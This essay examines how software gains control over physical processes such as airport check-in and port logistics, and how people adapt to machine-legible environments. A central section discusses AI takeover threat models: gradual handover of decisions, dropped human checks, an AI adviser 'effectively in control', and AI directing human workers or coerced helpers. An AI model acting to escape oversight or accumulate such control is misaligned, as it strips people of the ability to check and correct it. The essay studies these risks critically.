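# Digitalisation of physical processes: who gains control, and how people adapt to machine-legible environments

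## What it means to make a physical process legible to software

In the digitalisation of physical processes, software takes over the coordination of physical work, which people used to do with paper, telephones and their own eyes. The software senses what is there, works out what should happen and sends the instruction that makes it happen. At more and more points, an aircraft or a container doesn't move until a computer has identified and cleared it. This raises the question of who gains control over the work, and whether an AI system could come to hold that control. It also raises the question of how far people end up rearranging their surroundings and habits so that machines can handle them. Most of the vocabulary for discussing both questions comes from an economist, a political scientist, a philosopher and two geographers, who wrote before AI systems could run much.

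### The loop that replaced the clerk

The economist W. Brian Arthur opens *The second economy* (2011) by comparing airport check-in around 1990 with check-in in 2011. In 1990, a traveller handed a paper ticket to an agent at a counter, who registered the traveller on a computer, notified the flight and took the luggage. By 2011, the traveller put a card into a machine and received a boarding pass and luggage tag three or four seconds later. During those seconds, servers at airlines and government agencies exchanged messages about the traveller's name, flight and seat, and the aircraft's weight balance.

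Arthur's other example is freight passing through Rotterdam. People with clipboards used to register each arrival, check it against the manifest (the list of what a shipment should contain), fill in the paperwork and phone the next destination. In 2011 the shipment went through a portal that read its RFID tag, a small chip that responds to a radio signal with an identifying code. Computers at the portal exchanged data with the shipper, the depots and the destinations, dispatched the goods and rerouted them if there was a better route.

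Both scenes follow the same loop of sensing, computing and triggering. The clerk walked up to the crate and read its number, compared it with the manifest to work out where the crate should go, then made a phone call or filled in a form that let a driver load up. Now a radio tag identifies the crate, a program compares database entries, and a message opens a gate or puts a job on a driver's screen. From outside, the crate's journey may look identical. But one person used to do all of this, and could take into account things that no step strictly called for. The clerk could notice that the crate was leaking, which a portal registers only if someone has fitted a sensor for leaks. The clerk could also recognise a regular customer from a misspelt name on the manifest, or decide that a lorry running ten minutes late was worth waiting for.

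Arthur compared the loop to a bacterium that senses glucose, changes its internal state and swims towards the sugar. Biologists call that behaviour intelligent, and Arthur used the word in that sense, without claiming that the loop understands anything. So the loop does not need AI as people now use the term. A fixed rule, such as opening a gate if the code is on a list, is enough to complete the loop. If an AI model does the computing step instead, nobody has written down the rule that determines the choice.

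The software, data and networks that carry out this loop form the *digital layer* of a process. Its *operator* is the firm, state body or AI system that runs the layer day to day. The operator may not be the legal owner. For example, an airline can check in its passengers on a system that it rents. *Airport code/spaces* (Kitchin and Dodge, 2009) describes airport systems that developed piecemeal, with many owners, a complicated set of leases and service contracts, and no central control. In such an airport, the digital layer can have a different operator at each counter.

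### Arthur's estimate

Arthur made what he called a very rough estimate of the second economy's size. American labour productivity (output per hour worked) had grown at some 2.5 to 3 percent a year since 1995, and studies he thought pretty good attributed 65 to 100 percent of that growth to digitisation. From these figures he took the second economy's contribution to be 2.4 percent a year. At that rate, output doubles in about 30 years (1.024³⁰ ≈ 2.04). Arthur attributed the added output to the second economy, which would therefore be as large in 2025 as the physical economy was in 1995.

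This assumes that the labour force is constant, so that productivity and output grow at the same rate, and that the pace holds for three decades. Arthur's own inputs also allow growth rates from about 1.6 percent (65 percent of 2.5) to 3 percent, not only 2.4 percent, which puts the doubling time between 23 and 43 years. The most important assumption is in the last step, which treats the growth that digitisation caused as the size of a digital economy. If a better booking system lets an airline run more flights, the extra flights count as part of the second economy, although they use aircraft, fuel and crew.

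Productivity growth slowed after 2007, to 1.5 percent a year from late 2007 to late 2019 and 2.1 percent from then until mid-2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, 2026). Combined with Arthur's 2.5 to 3 percent for the years before 2007, these rates imply that output per hour in 2025 was 1.8 or 1.9 times its 1995 level. The second economy is a little smaller than Arthur expected if digitisation accounts for all of that increase, and about half the size of the 1995 economy if it accounts for 65 percent.

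In defence, Arthur (2017) argued in *Where is technology taking the economy?* that the statistics miss much of the gain because many digital services have no price. When free email replaces paid post, measured GDP falls although nobody has lost a service. He pointed out that an economy that supplied everything automatically and for free would have a GDP of zero. That seems right about GDP, but it also undermines the estimate, because the 2.4 percent figure came from the same statistics.

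Two direct counts of the US digital economy centre on what digital businesses sell, and neither includes all the flights and shipments that could not happen without those goods and services. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *How Big Is the Digital Economy?* (2023) puts the digital economy at 10.0 percent of American GDP for 2022, counting hardware, software, e-commerce margins and priced digital services. ITIF's *US Digital Economy Output Reached 18 Percent of GDP in 2024* (2026) reports a wider count, by John Deighton and Leora Kornfeld, of $4.9 trillion.

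Economic size matters less for control than one might expect. The software at a port gate may be worth very little compared with the cargo behind it, but the cargo cannot leave until the gate opens. Arthur wrote that the second economy was "running an awful lot of the economy", and that people design it but are not directly involved in running it. In 2011 he was worried about jobs, with fewer people working behind airline desks and many having no way to share in the prosperity. By 2017 he was more concerned with distribution, though he briefly mentioned growing dependent on automatic helpers that know too much about us. He did not address who could use the second economy to stop, exclude or direct other people.

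### Legibility

Before software can act on a crate or a traveller, somebody has to create a matching record that the software can find. States kept such records on paper for centuries. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott called the result *legibility*. A population or landscape is legible when records describe it in standard categories that an outsider can read and act on.

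Most Europeans, for example, had no hereditary surname until at least the fourteenth century. Neighbours identified each other by given name, adding a trade, a place or a father's name when needed. This was not enough for a tax collector from elsewhere, especially in England, where, in Scott's illustration, six Christian names covered 90 percent of the men. Permanent surnames solved this problem, and in Scott's account they were nearly always a state project.

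In the Philippines, the Spanish tried to introduce permanent surnames in a few years, a change that had taken generations in Europe. In November 1849 Governor Narciso Clavería decreed that Filipinos take surnames assigned by local officials from an alphabetical catalogue. Each town received a few pages, so whole towns ended up with surnames starting with the same letter, and in the Bikol region these initials still follow alphabetical order from town to town along the coast. Teachers had to forbid their pupils to use any other name, and officials could not accept a petition or deed without the new one. The forecast behind the scheme was that the list might cost 20,000 pesos to make and would bring in 100,000 or 200,000 a year.

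Scott draws two general points from cases like this. The first is that records leave out local knowledge. Neighbours could infer a person's age, kin or standing with the speaker from a customary name, but not from a surname taken off a list. The Filipino registers also rarely included people's previous names, so officials found it exceptionally hard to trace property and tax payments back to before the change. Scott's second point is that records change what they describe. Clavería's officials assigned surnames from a catalogue instead of recording existing ones. Although many returns were incomplete or never arrived, the vast majority of Filipinos had names from the catalogue by the twentieth century.

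People sometimes change their own surroundings in response to how they are recorded. Scott's later essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) describes the French tax on doors and windows, which an assessor could calculate by walking round a house and counting them. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, which damaged rural health for more than a century.

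Legibility increases what the people who hold the records can do, and they can use it to help or to harm. The same essay gives the example of someone bleeding after a car crash on the Durham Road, in a part of Connecticut where locals use that name for several roads. The ambulance crew needs to hear "Route 77" to know which one. In May 1941, under Nazi occupation, Amsterdam's statistics office used compulsory declarations and an unusually thorough population register to draw a map with one dot for every ten Jewish residents. The map guided the round-ups. Dutch officials had built up the capacity that the occupiers took over, and Scott comments that the same information could in principle have been used to feed those people.

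A setting is *machine-legible* when software can identify and track what is there without human interpretation. Scott thought that large firms simplify the world just as states do, except that a firm's simplifications have to be profitable, so his concept of legibility applies to airlines and warehouses with little adjustment. The official facts Scott described are mostly static and aggregate, such as the number of taxpayers, or of trees of a given size, at the last count. Software can also keep a separate record for each parcel, update it at every scan, and act on it without an official's involvement.

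### Envelopment and code/space

Good records are often not enough for a machine to work, so people also rebuild its surroundings. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2019), in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, calls this *envelopment*, after the "envelope" in industrial robotics, which is the space within which a robot can work. A dishwasher is a waterproof box built around the few things its machinery can do, rather than a robot that washes up at a sink as a person would. A person still has to fit odd-shaped dishes into the rack. In car factories, engineers design whole halls this way. They build an artificial environment around industrial robots instead of sending them out into the world to build cars, as Floridi (2016) observed in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*.

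Floridi explains why this works by distinguishing a task's complexity (how much computation it takes) from its difficulty (how much skill it takes). Tying a shoelace takes few steps but nimble fingers, while washing a large load of dishes takes many steps but very little skill. Machines are good at long computations and bad at fiddly handling, so engineers rearrange the task until it takes more computation and less skill. More capable machines need less rearrangement. In 2019 Floridi thought a driverless shuttle was plausible at an airport but very unlikely on his village's school run, which has snow and gaps in satellite coverage.

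Envelopment can go so far that people cannot read the data or keep up with the programs using it. Floridi's *Enveloping the World* mentions settings such as financial markets, where sometimes the only data available are machine-readable and programs act on them in fractions of a second. Floridi had already warned in *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (2011) that people might have to adjust to such surroundings.

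*Flying through code/space* (Dodge and Kitchin, 2004) uses the term *code/space* for a place that stops working as intended when its software fails. The standard example is an airport check-in hall, which can serve only as a waiting room when its computers are down.

Whether a place is a code/space depends on its *manual fallback*: the staff, skills, paper and equipment that let a process run without its digital layer. A city street with cameras and a traffic-management system is not a code/space, because when the computers fail it still carries traffic, though less well. Kitchin and Dodge still count a place as a code/space if its fallback is too slow to handle the volume and a backlog builds up. A surviving written procedure is not enough, because people must also be able and allowed to use it. By 2004, check-in agents had neither the training nor the authority to check anyone in by hand.

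### Halting, refusing and steering

"Control" over a process can mean several things, including three distinct powers. A *power to halt* exists if the process stops when the digital layer stops. The operator has a *power to refuse* if it can exclude a particular person, vehicle or cargo while the rest goes on. It has a *power to steer* if it decides what happens next, who does it and how fast.

A multi-storey car park with a number-plate camera at the barrier can have all of these on a small scale. If the computer crashes, the barrier stays down and nobody gets in or out. If the operator puts a plate on a list of unpaid fines, the barrier keeps that car out but lets others in. And if a screen assigns each arriving car to a particular level, the operator is steering drivers, as long as they follow its directions.

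Refusing requires more than halting. The layer has to tell one car from another, which requires legibility, and a physical barrier has to hold the car back. It also matters whether anyone on the spot can undo the refusal. Kitchin and Dodge noted that a passenger whom the check-in system fails to recognise cannot fly at first, but that an agent can sometimes resolve the problem at the keyboard. Steering requires still more, because people have to carry out the instructions unless machines do the work. Airport staff worked around their systems when the job required it, for instance by sharing log-ins, and managers tacitly let them.

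Outages are the most visible evidence in arguments about software and control, but they show only that a process stops when its software fails. Dodge and Kitchin report that more than 200 flights did not take off when the computers at Tokyo's air traffic control centre crashed in March 2003. The crash proved that those flights depended on the centre's computers, but nobody chose it or gained anything by it. A power cut might have had the same effect, and few people would conclude from that that the electricity company controls the airspace. Other evidence would be needed to establish whether anybody could have used the computers to ground one airline while letting the others fly, or to set the order of departures.

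Scott observes that workers in a work-to-rule strike can bring production almost to a standstill by following the rulebook to the letter, because production relies on improvisations that no rulebook contains. The firm cannot do without these workers, but that does not put them in charge of what the factory makes. They may be able to bargain for a say in it because they can threaten the stoppage, time it and call it off. An operator who could do the same with a digital layer would also have bargaining power, which a crash does not provide.

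The inference also fails in the other direction. Suppose an attendant can lift the car park's barrier by hand whenever the computer goes down. The operator then has no power to halt, and an outage will pass almost unnoticed, but the operator can still turn away any car it chooses when the computer is working. Proving a power to refuse requires a case where a particular car was stuck outside a working barrier and no attendant could let it in. Steering is harder to prove, because it requires finding instructions that people carried out but would not have chosen for themselves.

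## The two arguments: AI gains control, and people adjust to machines

The case for thinking that AI could come to control physical processes is mainly about steering. An AI would not need to break into anything. People would hand decisions over to it one at a time, for ordinary commercial reasons, and later find that taking them back was too expensive. Several writers on AI risk have supplied parts of this argument, which rests on four premises:

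1. Physical processes come to run through software, so whoever or whatever directs the software directs the process.
2. Firms and governments put the most capable AI they can get in charge of that software, because it pays.
3. They stop checking the AI's decisions, because checking is slow.
4. They build so much around the AI that removing it costs more than they are willing to pay.

If all four are true, an AI can end up directing physical processes without having seized them.

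Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) gave an early version of the argument that AI gains control in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones. They thought AGIs might become dangerous by suddenly growing far more numerous or intelligent, but could also become dangerous without a sudden jump. AGIs could begin as obedient tools and make more and more of the decisions as people came to rely on them. They would become harder to replace over time, even if they stopped obeying.

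In 2018, Kaj Sotala discussed growing reliance on AI under the name "gradual takeover". *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* describes a scenario in which people know that letting AIs run things is risky, but the AIs are profitable and a lot now depends on them. Sotala offered this as one of several possible paths, to show that the danger is not limited to a single scenario in which an AI escapes from its makers. He did not say how likely it was.

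*Takeover Not Required* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the stronger claim that people should expect this by default. It predicts that humans will "hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically". MIRI campaigns for developers to stop before their systems become too powerful to control, but the essay gives only its author's views.

### Handing over the keys

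Sotala and Yampolskiy give an economic reason why firms would do this. Once a machine does a job almost as well as a person, buying and maintaining it may cost less than paying a salary. When they wrote, engineers often had to redesign AI systems for each new task, which held automation back. But as automation went on, the remaining jobs would increasingly be those that need flexibility, so the reward for building a more general system would grow.

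MIRI's essay adds competition as a reason AI gains control. In 2016 Google used AI from its DeepMind lab to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 percent. A saving like that is an advantage at first, but competitors soon have to match it. The same could happen with machines that move. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that AI companies might voluntarily put their systems in charge of fleets of robots. The longer AI takes to become very capable, the more robots there will be for it to run.

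However, a capable AI could run each process without any one AI running them all, because different systems are good at different things and firms choose different suppliers. An AI that runs the cranes at one port does not control the ships, or the port down the coast. MIRI's essay concedes that control could stay divided like this forever, but argues that each leading lab is trying to build one system that does everything best, and that customers will connect such a system to everything. But more than a year and a half after the essay was published, several companies are still competing for first place.

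### Dropping the checks

The essay's main example is two investment firms that trade on the recommendations of equally powerful AIs. The first firm employs a team that tries to understand each recommendation before the firm acts on it, by asking the AI for explanations, studying its code and running simulations. The second firm does what its AI recommends. If the AIs reliably beat human traders, the second firm makes far more money, because it can carry out hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

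The argument fits trading unusually well because a computer can complete a trade in a fraction of a second, so when a person has to check the trade, the check accounts for nearly all the time it takes. A crane, by contrast, takes a minute or more to move a container, so a person can check the next lift while the crane finishes the current one.

A firm that cares only about its own money keeps a check as long as the probability that it catches a bad decision (*p*) times the loss this prevents (*L*) is greater than the cost of the check per decision (*c*). Suppose, with invented figures, that checking each lift costs a port $5 in wages and waiting. If the checker catches a million-dollar mistake once in 10,000 lifts, the check saves $100 per lift on average, far more than it costs. If the software improves until there is only one such mistake in a million lifts, the check saves an average of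 $1 per lift and the port drops it.

That may be sensible. But if the port would pay only a hundredth of the damage and shipowners and neighbours would bear the rest, the check is worth only $1 per lift to the port, even at the higher error rate. The port then drops the check, although it saves $100 per lift in total. Regulators can deal with this by making the port liable for the whole loss or by requiring the check.

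Regulators have restrained automated trading. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the "flash crash" of 2010, to which rapid automated trading contributed, as a case of machines acting before a supervisor could react. Within weeks, American regulators approved circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too fast. Firms still traded without a person approving each trade, but exchanges could now pause this trading.

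A check can also remain formally in place after it has stopped working. Sotala describes an AI that is "confined but effectively in control". Officially it only advises a company, but its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. One could test who controls such a company by slipping in some bad recommendations and seeing whether anyone objects. This would reveal more than counting how often managers overrule the AI, since a low count could simply mean that they are following good advice.

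MIRI's essay predicts that people will be unable to follow at least some of the plans of an AI far more intelligent than they are, much as a chess novice cannot tell why a grandmaster moved a piece. A check that depends on understanding the AI's reasons would fail for those plans. Other checks could still work. For example, a person can refuse a lift above the crane's rated load without knowing why the software proposed it.

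### Taking the AI out again

If people came to regret all this, they could physically switch the AI off, but the essay calls this a "fabricated option" because nobody should expect them to do it. Suppose researchers discovered that shutting down the internet for three days would prevent a catastrophe. Governments that distrust one another would all have to agree, and opponents would organise immediately. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electric power nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary dimming of lights for one minute.

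On this view, each better AI also makes it harder to go back. If AI lets a hospital save 200 lives a week instead of 100, removing it means that 100 more patients die each week. Nobody would accept that, even if saving 100 had seemed good enough a year earlier.

But the hospital could switch to a rival AI and go on saving 200 lives a week. The same essay points out that AI makes it cheaper to change suppliers, because it can convert old data and rebuild software, which people used to do by hand. Society may be unable to do without AI even if each customer can easily do without any particular one. An AI has little control over a customer that can replace it next month, unless the replacement would behave in the same way.

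The examples are also very large. Taking AI out of one port needs no agreement between governments, and the cost depends on how well the port can run without it. A regulator could require the port to keep trained staff and practise working without the system. A port might not do this voluntarily, because it costs money every year, even when nothing goes wrong. Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves listed regulation among the most promising medium-term responses to AGI risk.

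An AI gains control only when people let it make decisions and fail to check them. Dependence alone does not give it control, even where removing the AI is impractical, but the difficulty of removing it makes unchecked delegation last.

### Owners, machines or nobody

The argument can also be about the people who own the digital layer instead of the AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy separated the two cases, noting that automation could transfer more and more wealth and power to the owners of AGIs, but concentrating on AGIs that behave in harmful ways their owners never intended.

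The argument that owners gain power does not depend on advanced AI. A port company that uses a list of number plates to keep out a competitor's lorries has gained power over that competitor, even if the program that reads the list is very simple. For the AI itself to gain power, its choices have to differ from what the owner wants, and the owner has to miss this or be unable to do anything about it. One way to distinguish the two cases is to have the owner order a change. If the owner tells the system to serve small customers first and it does so, the owner is in control, however many decisions the AI makes. A company's growing power through its software is therefore not evidence that it is losing control of the software.

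It is also possible that nobody gains control. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over their civilisation through incremental improvements in AI, without any coordinated attempt by AIs to gain power. This would happen because machines would compete with people in almost every role people now fill, including work, decision-making, art and companionship.

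Gradual disempowerment makes rivalry between AIs less reassuring. Ten competing AIs could each run a port, so that no single AI controlled shipping, but people wouldn't control it either. Port operators have a reason to consider what dockers want if the dockers can strike. They lose that reason once machines replace the dockers. One hopeful reply is that people could still live well on property they own and the law protects. But a society that has handed most of its work to machines may also have handed over much of its policing and its courts, and owners would then depend on machines to enforce their rights.

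Steering people also does not require giving them orders. Törnberg and Uitermark's *The Ascendance Of Algorithmic Tyranny* contrasts online platforms with the record-keeping state that Scott described, which sorted people into fixed categories and commanded them. It describes platforms as setting the terms on which people interact, detecting the resulting patterns and adjusting the terms. Uber governs its drivers this way through ratings and automated incentives. A higher fare, for example, can draw drivers across a city.

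This makes steering harder to prove, because there may be no instruction to find. An investigator would have to compare what drivers did before and after the terms changed. It also weakens the objection that control is spread among many parties, since thousands of independent drivers can all work on terms that one company sets. Törnberg and Uitermark make a similar point about X, whose users interact as they like under algorithms that its owner can alter. But their point is about owners, and it is little help in judging whether an AI could escape from its owner.

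Their contrast with Scott seems too sharp for physical processes. They write that digital power does not need to see individuals in quite the way states did, but Uber cannot pay or rate a driver without a record of that driver, and a port gate has to open for one particular lorry. Platforms have added incentives but still keep individual records.

### Who mends the cranes?

Software can direct cranes and lorries, but people still repair the cranes, mine the metal used to build them and keep the power stations running. This is probably the best reason to doubt that directing the software means directing the process. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, is a debate between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee about how long this dependence on people will last. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Lee writes the publication Understanding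 AI.

Cotra and Lee were forecasting "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems with enough robots, mines, factories and power plants to maintain themselves and keep multiplying if every human died. Cotra thought this more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median forecast was 50 years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

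Lee is sceptical because he has watched robots spread slowly even after they work. Six years before the conversation, he went to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry people's lunch at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere, although he doesn't think they needed any major breakthrough. Lee thinks humanoid robots have further to go, because their hands are much worse than human hands and the robots break down too often. Even after somebody builds one that matches a person, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones.

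Cotra thinks that today's humanoid robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies, and that their brains will improve quickly. She asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. The doubling was hypothetical, and neither of them had observed such a trend. Ten doublings from 10,000 robots a year, roughly her figure for current production, would bring output to about 10 million a year and the total built to about 20 million. She guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, so the number of robots would at least be of similar size. Lee accepted that manufacturing trends are predictable once they start, but said that repair is a separate problem, because a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week can't replace a worker who lasts 30 years.

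They also disagreed about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expected companies to train AI on this kind of work because automating it would be profitable. She also expected AIs to get better at working things out by trial and error. She thought it was hard to rule out that AI could bypass humanoid robots by designing tiny semi-biological machines that copy themselves.

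Cotra and Lee partly agreed on the question that matters most for control, which is whether AIs could run a society by directing human workers. Cotra asked about a society of AIs sustained by a thousand people doing unskilled work, wearing head cameras and taking directions from the AI through earpieces. Lee thought it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because somebody has to be at the mine in Chile to do the 1 percent of the job that the machines can't do. But he agreed that, if people were willing, AI could in theory run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people can.

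So an AI can depend on people for physical work and still direct them. The people with earpieces could still stop work together, and Lee did not think they would put up with the arrangement. The need for maintenance is a strong reason to doubt that an AI could do without people, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could direct them. Cotra would like somebody to work out how many people the AI supply chain needs and track the number over time. She argues that once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers might be enough for an AI takeover. Lee would watch humanoid robots in particular. If few were being built while specialised machines improved rapidly, he would take it as a sign that people still had an essential role.

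### Fitting in with machines

People may rearrange their lives around machines whether or not any AI is in control. Floridi argued in 2011 that drones and driverless vehicles were moving around more easily because their surroundings suited them better, and that true machine intelligence had not arrived. He expected this fitting of surroundings to machines, which he called envelopment, to build on itself. He warned that technologies could "constrain us to adjust to them" because nothing else worked as well, or at all.

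The car park with a number-plate camera shows how this could happen. At first, a driver with a muddy plate can go to the attendant, who lifts the barrier. Most drivers find it quicker to keep their plates clean. As fewer of them need the attendant, the operator closes the booth to save a salary. Each of these steps made sense to the person who took it, but together they leave every driver needing a plate that the camera can read, which nobody decided to require.

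Floridi thought only some of these demands were worth resisting. People could reject the worst and tolerate others, especially those that did little harm or would last only until somebody found a better design. Designers who foresaw what a machine would require of its users could also make it less demanding.

In a later interview with Maciej Chojnowski, Floridi described a subtler process that works through convenience. He imagined someone born at the time who receives automated recommendations every day until the age of 21, and asked who would have shaped what by then. He thought people are easily influenced and often prefer to follow. Unlike in the car park example, this person can ignore every recommendation and still get through the day. The thought experiment provides no evidence about what 21 years of recommendations would do.

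In *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), the law professor Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger made the fullest case that such influence is dangerous. They use the term "techno-social engineering" for processes in which technology and social forces together affect how people think, perceive and act. They fear that people are becoming predictable and, worse, programmable. Their everyday example is the "I agree" button, which people click because reading the contract takes time and changes nothing. The Economist's *Is technology re-engineering humanity?* summarises their point by saying that the design is "training" people not to read.

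Clicking "I agree" is a reasonable response to a contract that nobody can negotiate. Frischmann and Selinger compare the accumulation of such choices to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by adding a sheep to a shared pasture until together they ruin it. Here, people would ruin their own capacity for judgment. The comparison explains how individually sensible choices could cause harm, but it does not establish that they do. That would require measuring a decline in judgment, which is harder to see than overgrazed grass.

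One physical example comes from Oral Roberts University, which drew journalists' attention in 2016 for requiring students to buy and wear Fitbits, wrist-worn trackers that count steps, for physical education. Students had to reach 150 minutes of elevated heart rate a week, and the tracked activity made up as much as 20 percent of their grade. They had previously recorded their exercise by hand. The university had consent forms and other safeguards, and the privacy objections soon died down.

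Frischmann and Selinger think the students still lost something. A student with a journal has to think about what she did and how it will look to other people. After jogging for 21 minutes, she can write 21, round down to 20 or exaggerate to 25. They regard this decision as valuable practice in judgment, even though it makes cheating possible. The Fitbit takes the decision away and gets students used to giving data to companies whose interests may differ from theirs.

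How much the students lost depends on how they used their journals. Some may have reflected on their habits, and others may have filled in the whole week from memory on Sunday night. Frischmann and Selinger support their view with studies in which students who took lecture notes by hand understood concepts better than students who typed. These studies are suggestive, but taking notes in a lecture is quite different from recording exercise.

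For cases like this they propose a two-step test. An observer first determines, by experiment or thought experiment, whether people in some setting are behaving like simple machines, so that a machine could replace them without significant loss. If so, a metaphorical yellow light comes on. The observer then judges whether the setting is harming them, and the light turns red if it is or green if it is not.

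### Queues and protective envelopes

Frischmann and Selinger accept that people have long adapted to tools. They call techno-social engineering a constant in human history, and Frischmann told The Economist that civilisations have been re-engineering humanity for millennia. They argue that the scale has changed, as networked sensors spread through public places, homes and clothing. But scale alone can't make an adaptation harmful. Learning to read takes children years of drill and changes how they think, yet very few adults regret it.

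Being predictable is not necessarily bad. In the same interview in which he worried about recommendations, Floridi praised the English habit of queuing at bus stops because it makes good behaviour easier. Queuing makes people act much like machines, but it is also fair and lets them think about something else. Frischmann and Selinger's second step leaves room for this, but it is also the difficult part of their argument. In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, they admit that it is hard to know when technology has gone too far, because that depends on what matters about being human. Since people disagree about what matters, they want societies to leave room for different ways of living, including the freedom not to be always connected.

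In *AI and the path to envelopment* (2019), the philosopher Scott Robbins goes further and treats envelopment as a safeguard. He argues that although nobody can say exactly why a machine-learning system reached a particular decision, people can often accept this if they confine the system properly. To do so, they need to know its training data, inputs, purpose, possible outputs and boundaries. A program that plays the board game Go can only output a legal move, so it could do no harm even if someone connected it to security cameras all over the world. A driverless car on an open road, however, faces endlessly varied inputs, and its outputs can kill people.

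For Robbins, the walls of a dishwasher protect the people outside as well as helping the machine to work. This also answers the argument about control, since an AI that can do only a few harmless things will not take over a port. But he recognised that a confined machine may still have a bad purpose or do its job badly, and that the envelope itself may be unethical. A full envelope for driverless cars would keep pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers off the road. People who could not afford a new car might be left with crumbling roads because the money went into roads for machines.

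The important difference between envelopes is whose movements they restrict. A dishwasher and a road closed to pedestrians are both envelopes in Robbins's sense, but only the road raises Floridi's worry, because it keeps the machine safe by excluding the people who used to walk there. The dishwasher takes up some space under the counter and leaves the rest of the kitchen to people.

Robbins knew that a system with a short list of outputs can still do harm. A system that can answer only "admit" or "refuse" is tightly confined, but at a gate it can keep a person out. He would not let opaque systems make certain decisions, such as who may board a plane or get a loan. Sotala's infallible adviser is harder to deal with, because advice looks harmless and its power comes from how people treat it. Robbins also deliberately left out general AI, which by definition has no narrow function or fixed set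 of inputs, because he thought it was not even on the horizon. That was easier to believe in 2019 than it is now, when companies sell the same AI model for a huge range of jobs.

One of Robbins's own examples, software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of cardiac arrest, shows how adaptation can undermine an envelope. Robbins reasons that if the software misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it. This is true at first, but after several years an operator may have learned to wait for the alert and stopped listening for the signs herself. If the software then misses a case, a caller she would once have saved could die, even though the software still works as its makers said it would.

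### Telling harm from learning

As that example suggests, one kind of evidence is how people perform without the machine. Researchers could play recorded calls, without alerts, to operators who have used the software for years and to similar operators who never have. If both groups recognise cardiac arrest equally well, the experienced users have gained a tool without losing a skill. If the users do worse, they have come to depend on the software. Researchers could test fitness trackers in the same way by assigning Fitbits to some classes and journals to others for a year, then taking both away. Frischmann and Selinger's theory predicts that the journal writers would then judge their own exercise better.

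Losing a skill matters more when the machine can fail and somebody has to take over at once, as with emergency calls, or when the skill was valuable for its own sake. In other cases the loss can be harmless. Hardly anyone who uses a washing machine needs to be good at washing clothes by hand.

Tests of skill would not detect what changed at the car park, because drivers lost an alternative but kept their abilities. The evidence would be how long it takes and how much it costs to get in without a readable plate, and whether either has changed since the camera was installed. An adaptation is more worrying if the old way disappears, particularly for people who cannot adapt, such as a traveller whose fingerprints are too worn for a fingerprint scanner to read. Learning to type is less worrying in this respect, because someone who types can still write a letter by hand and post it.

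Asking people whether they mind adapting to machines would not satisfy Frischmann and Selinger, who think that technology is conditioning people to *want* to obey. They have a point, since people do get used to things. But if contentment and complaints both count as evidence of harm, no survey could show that an adaptation was harmless. Their claim needs evidence about what people can still do, and whether they depart from the routine when they have good reason to. For example, a dock worker who scans a leaking crate and sends it on has adapted badly, even if he is happy with the scanner.

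Some harms may not be visible where people interact with machines. An assessor counting windows for the French window tax would have noticed that peasants were building fewer windows, but not that their health was suffering.

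## Airport check-in and boarding

An airline passenger must pass through several computer systems before boarding, and no single organisation runs them all. Airports are a useful place to test both arguments because these systems fail often enough to show what staff can still do by hand, and governments use them every day to stop particular people from flying.

### From booking to seat

When a passenger books a flight out of the United States, a reservation system creates a *passenger name record* with her itinerary and contact details. Many airlines rent this system from a supplier. If the system goes down, the airline cannot sell seats or change bookings, though a passenger who already has a boarding pass may not notice.

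A booking does not guarantee a passenger a seat. Airlines use statistical models to predict how many people won't turn up, and sell more tickets than there are seats. When too many passengers turn up, staff tend to blame "the computer", but Dodge and Kitchin point out that the system has made no error. The airline has chosen to risk turning some passengers away so that its aircraft fly as full as possible.

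As departure approaches, the airline's *departure control system* assigns seats, records who has checked in and issues boarding passes. The airline or its supplier runs this system. Hindustan Times' *Software outage affects flight ops across world* (2026) reports an outage at Navitaire, which supplies such systems mainly to low-cost carriers. It lasted 43 minutes one February morning, then continued on and off for another 15. Four Indian airlines switched to manual backups. Queues grew at Delhi and some flights left slightly late, but an airport official knew of no immediate cancellations.

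Airlines at many airports share desks, kiosks and gates, so a counter can serve one airline in the morning and another in the afternoon. A specialist supplier such as Collins Aerospace or SITA usually provides the shared software, which agents at the airport need to reach their airline's departure control system. When that software fails, agents at the desk cannot reach the airline's records, even if the records are intact.

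The airline also needs a result from the government before it can issue a boarding pass. In the United States, it sends the passenger's full name, date of birth and sex to Secure Flight, a system run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). Secure Flight compares these with government watchlists and returns one of three results: she is cleared, she needs extra screening, or the airline must not give her a boarding pass. Until the result arrives, she cannot get a boarding pass, just as if she had been refused.

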